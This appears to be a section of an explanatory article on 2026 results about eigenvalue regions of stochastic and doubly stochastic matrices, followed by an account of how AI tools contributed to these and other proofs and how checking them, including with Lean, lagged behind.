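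Im λ³ + R · Im λ² + R² · Im λ = b(3a² − b² + 2aR + R²),

and the bracket is G(a, b) multiplied out. The same calculation for three rooms gives R + 2a, or (a + 1)² + b² − 1. This is 0 on the circle of radius 1 around −1, the curve that Ran and Teng had found for 3×3 matrices.

### How fast a reaction cycle must run

For one-way reaction cycles, the theorem also gives the smallest upper limit c on the reaction rates that still allows an oscillation with decay rate d and angular frequency ω. The oscillation requires the eigenvalue ν = −d + iω, which becomes 1 + ν/c in discrete time. Lowering c moves this point away from 1 along a fixed ray, so the smallest workable c puts it on the boundary of the ring's region. If ω is greater than d · cot(π/n), the ray misses the region and no reaction rates can produce the oscillation.

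For three stages, Verbeken and Ginis give the smallest limit as

c = (2d + √(d² − 3ω²))/3.

With d = 1 and ω = ½, this is 5/6, and the rates 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 achieve it. If the cycle can also run backwards, a total exit rate of 2/3 from each state is enough.

In any three-state chain with the eigenvalues 0 and −1 ± ½i, the three exit rates must add up to 2, so at least one of them is 2/3 or more. A one-way ring with all three rates equal to 2/3 has the right decay but oscillates too fast, with ω about 0.577. Slowing the oscillation in a one-way ring while keeping the same decay requires unequal rates, so at least one must exceed 2/3. A two-way ring can keep every exit rate at 2/3 because occasional backward steps slow the oscillation. Its forward rate is about 0.622 and its backward rate about 0.045.

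This answer is useful to a modeller because it guarantees that the oscillation exists, but it does not guarantee that the oscillation outlasts the other modes of the chain.

### Which matrices lie behind the boundary

The next papers returned to the matrices with no prescribed zeros. Mathematicians sort the polynomials for the arcs of the Karpelevich region into Types 0, I, II and III. Steve Kirkland and Helena Šmigoc had asked which row-stochastic matrices have one of these as their characteristic polynomial, the polynomial whose roots are all n eigenvalues of the matrix. They answered this fully for Types 0 and I. For Type III, they gave a construction and conjectured that it produces every such matrix.

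The smallest Type III case has five states and the polynomial x(x² − β)² − α², with β = 1 − α. One chain with this polynomial is a ring of five rooms in which a visitor always moves on to the next room, except from rooms 2 and 4, where the visitor moves on with probability α and otherwise goes back one room. One can also share the backward steps of room 2 between rooms 1 and 2, as long as their probabilities of moving on multiply to α. According to the conjecture, every other chain with this polynomial comes from rearrangements of this sort and renumbering the rooms.

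In July, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) proved this for every α greater than 0 and at most 1 in *The Type III realisation conjecture of Kirkland and Šmigoc*. The coefficients of the polynomial fix the total weight of certain short cycles, where the weight of a cycle is the product of its step probabilities. In the five-room case, the two-room cycles must have total weight 2β. The products of the weights of every two such cycles that share no room must add up to at least β². Five rooms can hold at most two such cycles without overlap, so a weighted form of Turán's theorem from graph theory limits the sum to β². The sum therefore equals β², which is possible only if the cycles fall into two classes of weight β each, the structure that Kirkland and Šmigoc had described.

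The conjecture fails at α = 0. In one counterexample, the visitor alternates between rooms 1 and 2 or between rooms 3 and 4, and room 5 leads to room 1. The polynomial is x(x² − 1)², as required, but no cycle passes through all five rooms. As with the ring of four, someone had to decide which endpoints to include in the theorem.

A companion paper, *Stochastic realisers of non-degenerate full-degree Type II reduced Ito polynomials* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), settles the corresponding question for a large class of Type II polynomials. Verbeken and Ginis also returned to prescribed zeros in *The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains* (2026), which determines the eigenvalue region of a family of chains on 2q states in which only two states have random transitions. That region touches the unit circle at exactly the same points as the region for all matrices of that size, but it contains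 no nonreal eigenvalue with an angle below 180°/q.

### Karpelevich's theorem with unequal coefficients

In September, Verbeken and Ginis published a self-contained proof of Karpelevich's theorem in Ito's form. They start with an eigenvalue z that lies as far from 0 as possible in its direction, and choose a polygon with as few corners as possible that multiplication by z maps into itself. Every corner must then land on the boundary, because if one landed inside, some matrix would have an eigenvalue further out in the same direction.

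After some adjustment of the polygon, following its corners from side to side gives an equation of the form

zᵉ(z^q − β₁)(z^q − β₂)⋯ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)⋯.

This is the product equation for a ring, with z^q in place of λ and an extra power of z in front. Karpelevich found a similar recurrence in 1951, but he first used geometry to make the coefficients equal. Verbeken and Ginis leave them unequal, keep track of the total angle, and apply Jensen's inequality, which shows that |z| is largest when all the coefficients are equal. This gives Ito's equation.

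They cite their ring paper for the convexity, so the idea that settled a special case in the spring had become a step in a proof of the general theorem by the autumn. Most of the difficulty in that proof, though, is in the geometry that produces the equation.

### Two papers on larger families

The October paper, *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior*, begins with chains whose states lie on a circle and all follow the same rule. For n such states, the region of possible eigenvalues is the regular polygon with n corners. Verbeken and Ginis then free some of the states from the rule and find that they must free about half to recover the full Karpelevich region. With ten states, freeing six is enough to reach each eigenvalue individually, but reproducing every complete list of ten eigenvalues requires freeing all ten.

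The November paper, *Eigenvalues of doubly stochastic matrices in large orders* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), returns to the Perfect–Mirsky conjecture, which was still open above size five. Verbeken and Ginis prove that the polygons are the whole region for every size of at least 450. They also show that the region at size five consists of the polygons plus the points between 0 and two short curves, and that at size six it consists of the polygons alone. The conjecture remains open for sizes 7 to 449.

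Their argument for large N uses the fact that a doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mixture of permutations. Draw one of these permutations P at random, using the weights as probabilities. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue z, then on average

Σ|v_P(i) − zvᵢ|² = (1 − |z|²) · Σ|vᵢ|².

The regular N-gon contains the disc of radius cos(π/N), so an eigenvalue outside the polygons would make 1 − |z|² smaller than sin²(π/N). For N = 450 that is less than 0.00005. The permutations would therefore have to rotate the entries of v almost exactly by z. If a permutation rotates them exactly by z, then z must be a root of unity, and the rest of the proof shows that approximate rotations don't produce eigenvalues outside the polygons either.

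This works by hand from N = 10³⁰. The proof relies on a computer to get down to N = 450 and to handle sizes five and six. For the two small sizes it uses certificates, which are identities that make an inequality obvious. For example, x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1 shows that the left side is always positive. Such an identity may be hard to find, but checking it takes only multiplication. The proof for size six uses 87 certificates. In February the team had advised others to hand expansions and inequalities to a machine, and two of its members did so here on a large scale.

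### What the authors say about their use of AI

| Paper (2026) | Stated use of AI |
|---|---|
| Rings of any size, June | ChatGPT 5.5 for organizing and presenting the proofs, typesetting and plots; ChatGPT 6 Astra for rewriting |
| Type III conjecture, July | No statement |
| Karpelevich's theorem, September | ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 for exploring proof strategies and connections; Codex 6.1 for rewriting, diagrams and checks |
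| Toeplitz interior, October | Discussions with AI tools led to the choice of family; GPT-6 Astra helped develop arguments and close gaps; Codex for rewriting, figures and numerical checks |
| Doubly stochastic matrices, November | ChatGPT Pro 6 helped find inequalities; GPT 6.2 Ultra wrote the checking software and certificates; Codex for exposition |

Going by these statements, the models moved from tidying up proofs to contributing to them within five months, though some of that change may just reflect fuller disclosure. None of the statements links to a chat, so readers can't follow this work as they can the ring of four, and the July paper gives them no information about it.

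Verbeken and Ginis also use the word from VUB's headline. They state that GPT 6.2 Ultra produced the software and certificates "fully autonomously", and that they then checked both. This is a much better use of the word than in March, because it applies to a specific piece of work and they name the people who checked it.

### More proofs than readers

In its March release, VUB had also asked whether vibe-proving would develop within a year as vibe-coding had. Proof production did so in about eight months, but proof checking, which Algaba had expected to become the bottleneck, developed much less evenly.

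*Bang–bang representation of 3×3 embeddable stochastic matrices* (August 2026) studies 3×3 matrices that can arise from a continuous-time Markov chain. Its sole author used GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex through a ChatGPT Plus account, in much the same way as in the Brussels work, with a person guiding the proof and taking responsibility for the result. The author supplied a report with the relevant identities and an overall strategy. ChatGPT helped solve the algebra and found a convenient family of critical matrices, and numerical exploration with Codex suggested what to prove about them. Several rounds of revision followed.

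Another August paper, *Anomalous current fluctuations in the stochastic XNOR hopping model* (2026), and its mathematical companion show how AI can produce proofs faster than a person can check them. The author wrote the first, a physics paper, with ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.6 Sol and carefully checked every derivation. AI had largely generated the companion paper, and the author reviewed its overall structure and selected calculations but had not verified every argument line by line. The author honestly disclosed this on release, but the remaining checking is left to readers.

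Specialists can solve the problem if they care enough about the result. Crouzeix's conjecture, from 2004, is also about matrices and regions of the plane. The numerical range W(A) of a matrix A is the set of values ⟨Ax, x⟩ for all vectors x of length 1, and it contains all the eigenvalues. Crouzeix conjectured that for any polynomial p, the matrix p(A) stretches no vector by more than twice the largest value of |p| on W(A). The factor 2 can't be smaller, because the 2×2 matrix with a 2 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere doubles the length of some vectors, while its numerical range is the disc of radius 1.

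Crouzeix first proved the inequality with a constant of 11.08 instead of the conjectured 2, and he and César Palencia later reduced this to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In 2026 a neurosurgery resident proved the full conjecture with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* (2026), Lorist and Schwenninger proved it by combining existing tools with a short new lemma, and they report that another proof appeared while they were writing theirs. *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* (2026) lists three independent proofs by September, from Jin, Lorist and Schwenninger, and Luo, and uses Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma to prove a more general conjecture that implies Crouzeix's.

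The theorem has several proofs by different routes, so confidence in it does not have to rest on one chat with a model, though each proof still needs its own check. Very few conjectures attract that many specialists, and the Ran–Teng conjecture did not.

Soon there were too many proofs to check most of them this way. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The Brussels team had spent much of its time looking for mistakes of this kind. Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts closely in a day, so the three withdrawals do not establish a low error rate.

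About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human readers would have to check the remaining 400 or so, unless those are formalized later.

Lean code had become much easier to produce. In February the Brussels team had skipped a Lean proof partly because of the extra engineering. By October, AI could write one for an ordinary research paper. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) reports that AI tools helped formulate its claims, draft its proofs and write the Lean version. Lean checked the numbered results, apart from some listed exceptions and two published results that the paper assumes. Readers therefore still have to look at what Lean was allowed to assume.

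The most extreme case was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the Lean community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. This proof avoided the bottleneck that Algaba had described, because people had to read only the statement, which takes a few lines in Lean, and any assumptions behind it.

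The certificate doesn't help much with the separate task of understanding the proof. Five days after the release there was a 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the original, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. That version is still far longer than anything a mathematician would read in full to learn why a theorem is true.
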